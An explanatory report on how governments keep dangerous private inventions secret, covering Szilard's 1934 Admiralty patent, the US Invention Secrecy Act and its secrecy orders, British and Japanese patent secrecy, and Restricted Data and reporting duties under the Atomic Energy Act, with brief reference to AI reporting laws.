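# Confidential disclosure of dangerous private inventions to governments: patent secrecy, nuclear classification and AI

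## Why a government would want to be told in secret

Confidential disclosure means giving information to a government, which keeps it from the public. Governments have most reason to want this when a dangerous invention comes from a company or lone researcher with no duty to report it. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials impose secrecy on patent applications, and the Atomic Energy Act lets them do the same for nuclear information, even when the government neither ordered nor paid for the work. More recently, legislators have begun to require AI developers to report certain dangers of their models to public authorities.

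Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had moved from Germany to London soon after Hitler took power, sought this kind of secrecy voluntarily. According to *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he had the idea in September 1933 that a large enough mass of an element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction if the element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He applied for a British patent in the spring of 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want the patent to become public. As he understood British law, the only way to prevent that was to give the patent to the government, so he assigned it, unpaid, to the Admiralty, which ran the navy.

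The arrangement rested on section 30 of the *Patents and Designs Act 1907*. Anyone who had improved an instrument or munition of war could assign the invention to the Admiralty or the Secretary for War. The department could then certify that the public service required secrecy, and the head of the Patent Office would keep the papers in a sealed packet until the patent's term ran out, unless the department waived secrecy. Showing an invention to the department did not count as publishing it, so an inventor could ask for an official opinion without endangering the patent. The Act did not require inventors to come forward or the department to seal anything.

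Szilard explained his ideas at the War Office's research department in Woolwich on September 27, 1935. Eleven days later the Director of Artillery, Coombes (1935), confirmed an earlier decision that his department had no reason to keep Szilard's patent specification secret. The Admiralty agreed to keep it secret, and it stayed under seal from 1936 until September 28, 1949.

The War Office letter was a reasonable reply given what anyone knew in 1935. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus that makes a bomb possible. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through Szilard's specification on the blog Restricted Data and concluded that it describes "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". Its first worked example passes two kinds of neutral particle back and forth between carbon and beryllium, including a paired neutron that nobody had observed. Szilard could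 not name an element that would do what he needed. He had given up by December 21, 1938, when he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Then he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and on January 26, 1939 he sent a telegram cancelling that letter.

Perrin (1949), an official in the atomic energy division of Britain's Ministry of Supply, told Szilard that the ministry thought the patent legally invalid and had no interest in it. Even so, the British checked with the US Atomic Energy Commission before agreeing to lift the secrecy. The state had kept the patent secret for thirteen years without using it, although an enemy would have learned very little from it.

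Keeping the idea from others may not have been Szilard's only aim. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, presents a study of his case by the researcher Katja Grace, who wanted to know whether it held lessons for advanced AI. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that the secret patent was mainly a way to get the attention of British officials, since technical and security staff would see a military patent and might then pay for experiments. They did not pay for any. Szilard's own account emphasizes secrecy. The two motives are compatible, and a government might likewise want confidential disclosure both to keep an invention from its enemies and to learn about it in time to act.

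Both came up again in 1939, with far more at stake. On March 3 Szilard and Walter Zinn, a colleague at Columbia University, showed that uranium emits neutrons when it splits. Szilard had already written to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to propose that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss such results only in private. Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, wanted to publish but agreed to wait. Then Joliot's group sent the same finding to the journal *Nature*. Fermi now saw no reason to wait, the head of the Columbia physics department agreed with him, and the American papers appeared in April. Szilard still thought that the Americans should have kept their results private. He believed, though nobody tested it, that Joliot would eventually have agreed to do the same if they could read his results and he could not read theirs.

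A published result is available to every government, including hostile ones. If the discoverers tell no one, an enemy may still make the same discovery, and the discoverers' own government will have prepared no defense and no program of its own. Telling that government in confidence could avoid both problems, but someone there has to understand what the inventor is saying, which the War Office could hardly have done in 1935. Secrecy at home also gains little time if a laboratory abroad is about to publish the same thing. Szilard was trying confidential disclosure in Washington by the autumn of 1939. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, he attended the first meeting of President Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium on October 21. Wellerstein doubts that the committee did much to speed up the bomb.

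### What a patent trades

It was odd for Szilard to seek secrecy through a patent, because patents exist to make inventions public. A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited term, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor must explain it fully enough for others skilled in the field to understand and use it. The US Supreme Court said in *Dubilier Condenser Corporation* (1933) that an inventor takes nothing from the public that it had before, and may keep the invention secret and profit from it for as long as the secret lasts. The government grants the patent in exchange for disclosure.

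That requirement worries defense ministries because a patent application often reveals much more than the product does. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, is the fullest congressional study of the subject from that period. It repeats an example from a Navy patent lawyer who testified in 1950. During the Second World War, the Navy had a copper-based hull paint, HP-15, that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. Before that, they had needed to dock about every six months. The lawyer said he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyze and reproduce it within a reasonable time. But a patent application for it, he said, "is a book which tells the complete story".

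The same requirement makes a patent office a convenient place to look for dangerous inventions. Inventors who want a patent submit complete technical descriptions at their own expense, whether or not they have noticed that the invention is dangerous. Szilard had noticed, but when he mentioned the chain reaction to two London physicists, G. P. Thomson and P. M. S. Blackett, they showed no enthusiasm for it. Officials who read patent applications might find dangerous inventions that a government would miss if it waited for worried inventors to come forward.

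If officials then order secrecy, the inventor has handed over the description, but the public cannot read it and the inventor does not get the patent, at least until the order ends. The House Committee on Government Operations thought this conflicted with the principles of the patent system and fell hardest on inventors outside the defense world. As the committee saw it, they could show their work to the public with no protection, or apply for a patent and risk losing control of the work to the government. An inventor can also keep the invention as a trade secret, as the Supreme Court had described in 1933, but this works better for a process inside a locked factory than for a device that any buyer can take apart.

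### Why ordinary classification does not reach private work

Most government secrecy in the United States rests on orders that presidents issue to the executive branch, currently Executive Order 13526 of 2009, rather than on patent law. Under this order, officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its release could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. They may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. People who work with classified information hold a clearance and have accepted the rules that come with it.

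A private inventor who has never seen a government secret may create something as dangerous as anything in a weapons laboratory, but the government does not own the invention and has no document of its own to classify. President Carter's 1978 order, which the House Committee on Government Operations quotes, barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the work drew on classified information that the researcher had already been given. The same paragraph of the order left the Invention Secrecy Act unchanged.

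A government contractor's invention can be both classified and subject to a patent secrecy order. In the 1960s the Conductron Corporation of Michigan made radar-absorbing ferrite tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were classified Confidential, and a separate secrecy order covered the company's patent application. By June 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap that it could not simply throw away. The Air Force, facing a disposal bill of about $650,000 for waste tiles at various sites, declassified the tiles that September. The secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975, more than four years after the tiles were declassified.

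The two American statutes are unusual because they can bind a person who has no contract with the government, no clearance and no access to its secrets. The Invention Secrecy Act does so when someone applies for a patent, and the Atomic Energy Act does so because of the subject of the information.

### Reporting, silence and use

A legislature can grant three powers separately, though people who argue about such laws often treat them as one. A reporting duty legally requires someone to tell a government body about an invention, finding or capability. A duty of silence legally bars someone from telling anyone else. Government use allows the state to build the invention, or act on what it has learned, with or without paying.

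Section 30 shows that a duty to report, secrecy and a right of use can exist separately. It did not require inventors to report anything. They could make binding promises of secrecy in the assignment, and the sealed packet also kept the invention secret. The Admiralty acquired the full right to use the invention but gained nothing from it. By contrast, recent laws on AI risk mostly require a report and generally leave the developer free to speak.

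Reporting, secrecy and government use also have different effects. A company that has to report an invention must do some paperwork and risks the government leaking the information or losing it to a spy. A company that has to keep an invention secret loses customers and credit, and other researchers unknowingly lose the chance to build on the work. Government use can help an inventor if the government pays and ruin one if it does not. Congress recognized part of this in 1951. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, earlier statutes compensated an inventor under secrecy only if the government used the invention, whereas the Invention Secrecy Act also allowed claims for damage from the secrecy itself. An argument that officials need to know about an invention therefore supports a duty to report it, but does not by itself show that the inventor should have to keep quiet, and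 assuming that it does causes a good deal of confusion.

A duty of silence raises two legal concerns, prior restraint and chilling effects. A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it happens, rather than punishment afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such bans, partly because the public never sees the words and so cannot judge whether the ban was justified. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful research, patenting or publication because they fear a restriction. For example, an engineer might drop a patent application for fear of a secrecy order, even if no official would have issued one.

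Neither term fits Szilard. He asked for his patent to be kept secret, so the government was not silencing him against his will. When he urged physicists to withhold their results in 1939, he feared a German bomb, not a penalty. Anyone trying to measure a chilling effect needs to know why people stayed silent, which outsiders cannot tell from the silence alone. A missing application might mean that the inventor feared the government, preferred a trade secret or lost interest.

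Several kinds of evidence show how these laws work in practice, and each has limits. Statutes and regulations set out what officials may order, but not how often they do so. Official counts of secrecy orders show the scale and the trend, but don't distinguish orders on vital secrets from orders on trivial ones. Statistical studies can compare inventors who received orders with similar inventors who did not, which is the closest available way to measure cause and effect. They depend on files that the government has since opened, so they are strongest on the distant past. Court records contain sworn detail and reasoned rulings, but only about people with the money and patience to sue. Case histories, like the one that Szilard's letters make possible, let a reader follow who knew what and when, but historians tend to choose dramatic cases. All of these sources record the harm secrecy caused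 better than the harm it prevented, because there are no files on attacks that never happened.

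## How a patent application is made secret

Suppose an engineer with no government contract designs a quieter submarine propeller and applies for a US patent. The Invention Secrecy Act (35 U.S.C. §§ 181–188) does not require the engineer to report the invention, but it lets officials show the application to the military and forbid the engineer to discuss the propeller.

### From filing to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application for sensitive material when it arrives. According to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023), a chapter of its examiners' manual, this includes provisional applications, which inventors file to secure an early filing date. Designated staff do the screening, but all examiners must watch for anything sensitive that an applicant adds later. The screening staff also identify inventions in which the Department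 of Energy or NASA might have rights, and determine whether the applicant may file abroad. USPTO cannot issue a patent until the application has cleared this screening.

In 1980 the screeners sorted applications into chemical, electrical and mechanical inventions and compared them with the defense agencies' lists of sensitive fields. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that in fiscal 1979 the screeners referred 4,829 of 107,409 applications to those agencies, and that 243 secrecy orders followed.

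The legal test depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, usually because it paid for the work. If it does, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires only that the head of the interested agency believe publication "might" harm national security. The agency notifies the Commissioner of Patents, who must order secrecy.

The government has no property interest in the engineer's propeller, so the law requires two decisions. The Commissioner first decides whether publication "might" be detrimental and, if so, must let the defense agencies inspect the application. Everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgment for the file. If an agency then concludes that publication "would" be detrimental, the Commissioner must order secrecy. Officials call this a John Doe order, after the armed services' nickname for inventors outside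 the defense world.

"Would" is stricter than "might", but the Act does not define "detrimental" or require an agency to show any evidence. The House Committee on Government Operations called the standard "subjective and absolute" and thought the damage standard for ordinary classified documents was easier to check.

It is also unclear who gets the benefit of the stricter test. At a 1951 hearing Roland Anderson, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission's patent branch, asked whether the government had a property interest if a contract gave it only a nonexclusive right to use an invention. Counsel for the House Judiciary subcommittee said the subcommittee would explain this in its report. The report counted some interests short of full ownership but did not address Anderson's example, and the question was still open in 1980.

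If an agency has a property interest in an invention, the Act lets only that agency request a secrecy order. The Patent Office was nevertheless sending the defense agencies applications from work funded by the National Science Foundation. The House Committee on Government Operations considered this contrary to the plain meaning of the Act. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* now rules out circulating an application when a defense agency has the property interest, but does not mention civilian agencies such as the foundation.

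### What the order forbids

The office issues three types of order. A Type I order covers unclassified technology with military or space uses. It allows wide use of the invention within the United States and lets the applicant seek patents in certain allied countries. A Type II order goes to companies that have a security agreement with the Defense Department, and requires them to treat the application like any other classified document. The engineer would probably get a Type III order, the broadest ban, which bars disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent. Type III orders go to the people with the least experience of government secrecy, though many come with a permit that relaxes the ban.

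An order covers the invention itself as well as the application. The engineer cannot publish an article about the propeller or explain it to a new employee. If the engineer has already described it to a US citizen in the United States, the engineer must tell that person about the order and the penalties for breaking it. If a foreigner already knows about the propeller, the engineer must not tell them about the order, but must tell the USPTO who they are, what they learned and when.

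Patent officials testified in 1980 that a secrecy order stays in force until it lapses or the patent office rescinds it, even if the applicant abandons the application. The House Committee on Government Operations pointed out that defense agencies took the opposite position on compensation, arguing that an invention had no recognizable value until the office had found it patentable.

Examination continues in the meantime. Examiners with security clearances judge the invention in a secure location by the usual standards, according to USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*, but they cannot issue a patent. If the invention qualifies, the office notifies the applicant and the agency, then suspends the case. The applicant can claim compensation once notified. An order does not mean the invention is patentable. In 1944 an assistant commissioner wrote that many orders covered material unpatentable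 on its face.

Each order lasts one year, and the Commissioner must renew it if the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The applicant can petition to have it lifted, for example by showing that someone has already published the same idea. An agency may also agree to lift an order if the applicant cuts the sensitive passages and the rest still explains the invention adequately.

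An applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only after losing a petition, and must do so within 60 days. The Act grants the appeal without mentioning a petition. Congress deleted a similar preliminary step from the 1951 bill, but the Patent Office put one back by regulation. Assistant Commissioner Rene Tegtmeyer defended this to the House Committee on Government Operations by saying that the people who knew most about the case could decide it promptly and cheaply. Between 1958 and 1980 the office forwarded three appeals, but it rescinded all three orders before the Secretary reached a decision. No Secretary had ever ruled on an appeal, so later applicants had no decision to rely on.

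USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses* sets out the rules against avoiding this process by applying in another country first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to seek a patent abroad, unless six months have passed since a US filing and no secrecy order is in force. A US application counts as a request for the license. Someone who has not filed in the United States must send the office a copy of the material and request a license.

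The six-month limit also puts time pressure on the government. In 1979 the Patent Office added a processing step before the security screening, and by January 1980 the queue had grown from 41 working days to 64. Each extra day left the defense agencies less time to review an application before the applicant could legally file abroad. The office suspended the new step.

An inventor who files abroad without a license normally loses the US patent, unless the error was harmless. Anyone who willfully files abroad without a license, or willfully discloses an invention in knowing violation of a secrecy order, can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. Congress set the same maximum penalties in 1941. The Commissioner may also declare the invention abandoned, and the inventor then forfeits every claim against the government based on it. As of 1980, the Justice Department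 had never prosecuted anyone under the penalty section.

### From wartime measure to permanent law

Congress first authorized patent secrecy on October 6, 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The Commissioner of Patents could withhold a patent that might help the enemy, but only while the country was at war. On July 1, 1940, while the United States was still at peace, Congress removed the wartime limit and let the Commissioner keep an invention secret for as long as he thought the national interest required. It added the foreign filing license and the criminal penalties in August 1941, and in 1942 it extended the arrangement for the duration of the war.

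The Army and Navy formed a joint board in 1940 to advise the Commissioner, who soon complained that it was recommending too few orders. Francis Vanderwerker, an Army lawyer, agreed with him in October 1941, writing that a single patent issued by mistake might do more harm than keeping a hundred applications secret unnecessarily. Throughout the war, the board recommended secrecy whenever it was in doubt. After the war, the Patent Office lifted most of the orders on November 30, 1945, and an official in its War Division thought that the atomic bomb might soon be the only secret left.

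The military wanted to regain the power to keep patent applications secret. In October 1949, three weeks after President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, a board memorandum noted that the Defense Department had given a peacetime secrecy law "Urgent" priority. The 1940 law would lapse once the war with Germany and Japan formally ended, and treaties ending it were expected.

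A House Judiciary subcommittee heard arguments about the bill on August 21, 1951. M. O. Hayes, a Navy patent lawyer who had helped to run the wartime board, asked the subcommittee to drop the requirement to renew orders every year. He said that with 3,000 orders, engineers who were already overloaded would have to re-examine ten every working day. Paul Rose, speaking for the American Patent Law Association, accepted that some secrecy was necessary in peacetime but called it "a drastic thing". He wanted to keep the yearly limit because many wartime orders had not received the review they needed. Edwin Willis, a Louisiana congressman who supported the bill, said that members were all thinking of something like atomic energy, but that the bill would also cover ship paint.

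The bill kept yearly renewal, but a draft dated the day of the hearing exempted any order in effect or issued during a national emergency. Such an order would last until six months after the emergency ended. Truman had proclaimed an emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and the subcommittee's counsel told members that yearly renewal would therefore not apply for quite some time. Representative Robert Ramsey said that patents might have to stay secret for years, and Rose agreed. The House passed the bill without debate, and Truman signed it on February 1, 1952.

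Truman's emergency outlasted the Korean War by 25 years. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended it on September 14, 1978, and the six-month grace period ended in March 1979. Until then, no agency had to review its orders each year. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that agencies had been required to reassess all their outstanding orders only twice, in late 1945 and again because of the 1976 law.

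Yearly expiry was the main protection the patent lawyers had asked for, but it had no effect for 27 years because it could not apply until an emergency ended, and no one had any particular reason to end it. The emergency clause is still in the U.S. Code, although the Patent Office now describes orders as lasting a year at a time.

### What Congress found in 1980

After the emergency ended, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on how the system worked. Its report concluded that the Patent Office "waits table for invention secrecy". The office must issue a secrecy order when an agency asks for one, and cannot lift it until the agency agrees. At most, it can try to dissuade the agency by pointing out that the invention is already public. When an application arrives with classification markings, the office checks whether the person who classified it had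 the authority to do so, but not whether the material should have been classified.

Officials far below the agency heads had come to make the agencies' decisions. The Act refers to the opinion of an agency's head, but section 188 lets agency heads delegate any of their powers. The Defense Department had delegated the work through the military services to the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, the successor to the wartime board, while technical staff in each service reviewed the applications.

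The subcommittee had asked for someone from the office of the Secretary of Defense to lead the Pentagon's witnesses in August 1980, but no one from that office came. The board's chairman, Richard Sciascia, answered that the board now had the responsibility, and that witnesses at hearings in the late 1940s and early 1950s had held about the same rank. The committee agreed about the earlier witnesses, but replied that they had appeared before the 1951 Act gave the main authority to the Secretary. It inferred that nobody in the Secretary's office understood the law well enough to testify. The office's failure to send a witness is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that secrecy orders were not a priority for senior officials.

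The board's rules also made orders easier to get than to remove. Any one of the three services could request an order, but all three had to agree to lift it. For example, a US patent application by William Butement and two colleagues remained under an order after corresponding patents had appeared abroad. In 1951 the board's members favored lifting the order by eight to one, but Army Ordnance objected. When the board asked for better reasons, Army Ordnance repeated its position. The order lasted until January 1959.

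Inventors could not find out in advance whether they were working in a sensitive field, because the list that guided the screeners was classified. The board had decided in 1948 to classify its lists, understandably, since a detailed list would show an enemy what the military was worried about. But by 1980 nobody had reviewed the classification of the 1971 list under President Carter's newer rules.

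A researcher later obtained the 1971 list, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010) published it. Most of the entries were closely tied to military uses, but the list also called for review of solar cells more than 20 percent efficient. In 2010 the government was still refusing to release the current list. FAS's document collection now includes a redacted edition from May 2009.

The Act lets an agency have an application sealed, so that not even examiners with clearances can read it, if the agency makes a "proper showing" that examination might jeopardize the national interest. When asked what counted as a proper showing, the Defense Department's witnesses said it would depend on the situation and presumably involve a letter. They did not know how the Commissioner judged such a letter. The department had two applications under seal, both from the Air Force, and renewed the orders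 on them automatically, without review.

Other answers were more reasonable. Until 1980 the standard order did not name the agency that had asked for it, so inventors had trouble knowing whom to argue with. Tegtmeyer said that most orders went to government contractors, who already knew which agency it was, and that a new form would name the agency. The form came into use in April 1980. Admiral B. R. Inman, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), blamed the trouble over two cryptography orders in 1978 on "not a faulty law but inadequate Government attention to its application".

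The House Committee on Government Operations thought the law was also at fault. It urged Congress to replace "detrimental" with a standard that an agency would have to show was met, to either require agency heads to request orders personally or provide for review of the requests, and to consider letting the Commissioner refuse. None of those changes is in the U.S. Code today. The committee's evidence was mostly about procedure, and it shows that hardly anyone outside the agencies could check their opinions but gives little idea of how often they were wrong.

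### Britain, Japan and the NATO agreement

In Britain, section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the head of the patent office restrict publication of an application if it contains a kind of information that ministers have listed as a possible risk to national security. He can also restrict publication, at first for a limited time, if it might endanger public safety. The Secretary of State then considers whether publication would be harmful and, if so, must review that decision within nine months of the filing date and at least once a year after that. Unlike the American Act, the British one has no clause that suspends these reviews during an emergency.

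Britain has also narrowed its control of foreign filing. Until 2005, any British resident had to get permission before applying abroad, or apply in Britain first and wait six weeks. The rule now covers only military technology and information that could harm national security or public safety. The maximum prison sentence for breaking either section is two years, as in the United States.

Japan abolished its old system of secret military patents in 1948 and went without one for more than 70 years. By the time it created a new one, Argentina and Mexico were the only other G20 countries without such a system, according to *特許出願非公開制度の概要*, an outline of the new system. The law creating it passed in May 2022, and its patent provisions took effect on May 1, 2024. Japan's patent office selects applications in technical fields that the government has listed publicly and sends them to the Cabinet Office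 for a security review. If the Cabinet Office designates an invention for protection, the patent office suspends publication and any decision on the patent, and the law restricts use and disclosure of the invention.

Japan's Cabinet Office must warn an applicant before it designates an invention for secrecy, and the applicant can still withdraw the application at that stage. An American applicant typically learns of the government's interest when the secrecy order arrives, and withdrawing the application does not lift the order.

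Japan had not designated any inventions for secrecy by the end of March 2026. In the first eleven months of the system, the patent office sent 90 applications for security review, according to the Cabinet Office's *2024年度 特許出願の非公開に関する制度における実施状況*. It sent another 106 the following year, according to the Cabinet Office's *2025年度 特許出願の非公開に関する制度における実施状況*. Applicants can also request a review themselves, but they did so in only four of the first 90 cases and five of the next 106. Inventors far more often asked the patent office whether the law allowed them to file abroad, with 1,305 inquiries in the first period and 922 in the second.

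Japan may have made no designations because its standard is high, or because few people seek patents there for dangerous inventions. Some applicants may also have withdrawn after a warning, which the published figures would not show. The system is too new for us to conclude much more, but it shows that a government can screen applications for two years without using a designation to keep anyone's invention secret.

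A secrecy order in one country would be of little use if an ally published the same invention. NATO members therefore signed an agreement in Paris in September 1960 to protect the secrecy of each other's defense inventions when the owners apply for patents in several member countries. The USPTO now lists 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States, including Australia, Japan and South Korea, which are outside NATO. The European Patent Office has no such agreement, so an applicant under a US order must apply in individual countries, through the agency that requested the order. Applying abroad preserves some of the inventor's rights there, but it also shares the secret with more governments.

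### Inventions that never reach a patent office

The patent laws of these three countries don't require anyone to apply for a patent. A company can instead keep a process as a trade secret, or a researcher can publish it immediately. American officials had recognized the problem by February 1941. An unsigned paper from that month, which the House Committee on Government Operations found in the advisory board's files, listed three ways around the 1940 law: applying for a patent abroad, sending a description abroad, or publishing one in the United States. According to the paper, complete control over the export of technical information "cannot be even approached except by complete censorship". Congress dealt with foreign applications that August.

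The Act still works that way. After one of the 1978 cryptography orders caused an outcry, Inman said that if the inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

The government has sometimes chosen not to file patent applications for inventions because it considered them too important. In 1937 an Army patent board made this decision about two inventions by William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker.

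David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, told the House Committee on Government Operations about an invention of his that stayed outside the patent secrecy system for sixteen years. In 1939 he thought of using rubber to bind an explosive. He wrote a patent application and had it notarized, but did not file it. He later gave a sample to the railroads' Bureau of Explosives, supplied the Navy with twenty pounds for testing, and tried to interest Firestone and other large companies. The Invention Secrecy Act did not stop him from describing the material to any of them. In July 1955, while the United Mine Workers were considering whether to finance production, he applied for a patent. The government imposed a secrecy order the following March, which lasted about a year. Moore testified that the order ended the union's interest.

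## How private nuclear information becomes classified by law

David Pelton Moore's explosive stayed outside the patent secrecy system for sixteen years because he did not apply for a patent. If he had thought of a better way to set off an atomic bomb after August 1946, the Atomic Energy Act would have made it secret, as "Restricted Data", as soon as he had the idea and before any official had seen it. On its face, the Act applies no matter whose idea it is. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", though neither phrase is in the Act.

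### From voluntary silence to the 1946 Act

Physicists kept nuclear results secret before any law required it. In June 1940, a year after Szilard's first attempt failed, Gregory Breit of the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee to read papers on fission before publication and send the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Journals would publish them later with the original dates, so the physicists would keep the credit. Arvin Quist's chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes a withheld paper that may have mattered a great deal, which showed that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

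Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov looked through American and British journals and noticed that Fermi, Szilard and others no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. The House Committee on Government Operations took this story from the historian David Holloway.

The Army took over American nuclear work in 1942 and classified everything about it, including its existence. When the war ended, Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced on December 20, 1945, favored the free exchange of basic science. It would have let a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information", and only within the terms of the existing Espionage Act.

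McMahon's committee changed its mind over nearly four months of hearings and closed sessions. News broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada, and the members could not find a workable line between basic science and technique. Secretary of War Robert Patterson also told them that the Espionage Act had gaps, including its failure to stop people from passing on militarily valuable information "discovered or developed by private persons".

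In April 1946 the committee renamed the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and created Restricted Data. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, explained in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations that this definition described the existing situation, since everything about the bomb was already classified and only a positive decision could release any of it. The Act, which became law on August 1, also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material, leaving private people little chance to produce atomic secrets.

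### What the definition covers

Congress replaced the law in 1954 so that private companies could develop nuclear power, but it hardly touched the definition. Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

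The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category.

The definition does not mention who produced the data, who paid for it or whether it drew on government secrets. A physicist without a clearance who works out a new bomb design at home has produced data concerning the design of atomic weapons. The definition also does not require the data to be dangerous. In a 1980 article reprinted by the House Committee on Government Operations, the law professor Mary Cheh pointed out that the definition could cover evidence that reactors are unsafe or a study of cancer among nuclear plant workers.

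Under a president's classification order, information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Quist describes the Atomic Energy Act as working the opposite way, since the government has the power to release Restricted Data but not to make something Restricted Data.

The Act restricts what people may communicate. Energy Department witnesses said in 1980 that no statute forbade merely possessing Restricted Data, and the House committee concluded that officials could not make private citizens submit their work for clearance. Quist, however, thought the law could prevent people without a security clearance from keeping Restricted Data they had created themselves. On either view, private authors have no duty to ask whether an idea is secret, but they have to guess, and they take some risk if they publish.

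### How information gets out

Everything in the three subjects starts out secret, so what the law covers in practice depends on what the government has released. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists under Richard Tolman drew up the first general policy for releasing information in November 1945. The committee thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty years.

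Quist reports in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that the Army had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, and that in 1947 some 120 scientists and engineers reviewed about 1,200 documents for the Atomic Energy Commission and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. Those 1,200 were a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of documents left by the wartime project.

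The Commission could also declassify a whole subject at once. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or the properties of elements above atomic number 90, so the properties of uranium and plutonium stayed secret. K. E. Fields, its general manager, told Congress in 1956 that new information in a declassified subject was not born classified. Declassifying a subject therefore covered future private ideas as well as old government papers.

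The 1954 Act made it easier to release Restricted Data. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission had to find that it could publish data "without adversely affecting the common defense and security", which was hard to show for almost any technical fact. The test under the 1954 Act is whether publication would pose "undue risk". The 1954 Act also requires the agency to review Restricted Data continuously and lets officials move some information about the military use of weapons into a separate category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

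The classification of Restricted Data has no time limit, though Congress considered one. A House version of the 1954 bill would have ended the classification of any piece of Restricted Data after three years unless officials specifically found that it should continue. The clause did not become law, so Restricted Data has never had even the yearly expiry that patent lawyers won for secrecy orders in 1951, at least on paper. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress a few years later that nobody outside the declassification office knew with certainty what it had released, and that outsiders dared not publish anything "except what they know to be stale".

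### Penalties and injunctions

As enacted in 1954, the law made it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that the disclosure would do so. A court could sentence someone who had that intent to death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it. People with authorized access, such as government scientists, could also be fined $2,500 for knowingly passing Restricted Data to someone not entitled to it, even without such intent or belief.

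Prosecutors had doubts about using these sections against outsiders. In views added to those of the House Committee on Government Operations, Representative Paul McCloskey wrote that Justice Department and FBI witnesses had said convictions of private citizens were unlikely. All jurors would have to agree, beyond reasonable doubt, on what the author had intended or had reason to believe.

The Attorney General can avoid a jury trial by asking a court for an injunction against any act that the nuclear agency believes will violate the law, and did so in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. To use this power, the government must first find out that someone is about to publish, whereas under the Invention Secrecy Act it issues an order to a particular patent applicant.

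### The duty to report nuclear inventions

Section 151 of the Act gives the government another way to find out about private nuclear inventions. Its current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It first bars patents on any invention "useful solely" in an atomic weapon and revokes earlier patents on such inventions. If an invention has other uses, the inventor can patent it, but the patent gives no rights over its use in weapons. In 1980, a federal appeals court read "solely" literally. Because laser-fusion fuel pellets had uses outside weapons, the court reversed the Patent Office's rejection of an application to patent them.

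The section then requires "any person" who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the nuclear agency. The report must include a complete description and is due within 180 days after the person first discovers, or first has reason to believe, that the invention is useful in this way. The person can instead file, within the same period, a patent application that describes the invention. The text still names the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in the 1970s, but the Energy Department now receives the reports.

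Congress had included a similar duty in the 1946 Act. A document released by the NSA contains what appears to be the wording, which covers inventions useful for making fissionable material or for military weapons. The 1954 Act extended the duty to atomic energy generally and gave inventors 90 days to report. In 1961 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required the agency to keep the reports confidential. The agency may not share information about them without the owner's permission, unless it must do so to carry out an Act of Congress or decides that there are special circumstances.

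That promise would have mattered to companies. In 1964, industry representatives commenting on another Commission proposal said that, in their experience, the agency had not always kept their proprietary information from competitors. But the promise gives companies only limited assurance, because the agency itself determines when the exception for "special circumstances" applies.

The Patent Office must also tell the nuclear agency about every application that, in its opinion, discloses a reportable invention, and give the agency access to it. Under the USPTO manual, forwarding an application is not a finding that the invention is useful or falls within the section. In 1976, the Energy Department's predecessor sent the Patent Office a list that shows how broadly officials read "useful". It included reactor cooling systems and steam equipment, radioactive sources for pest control and food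 processing, and lasers of any power that might help to separate isotopes.

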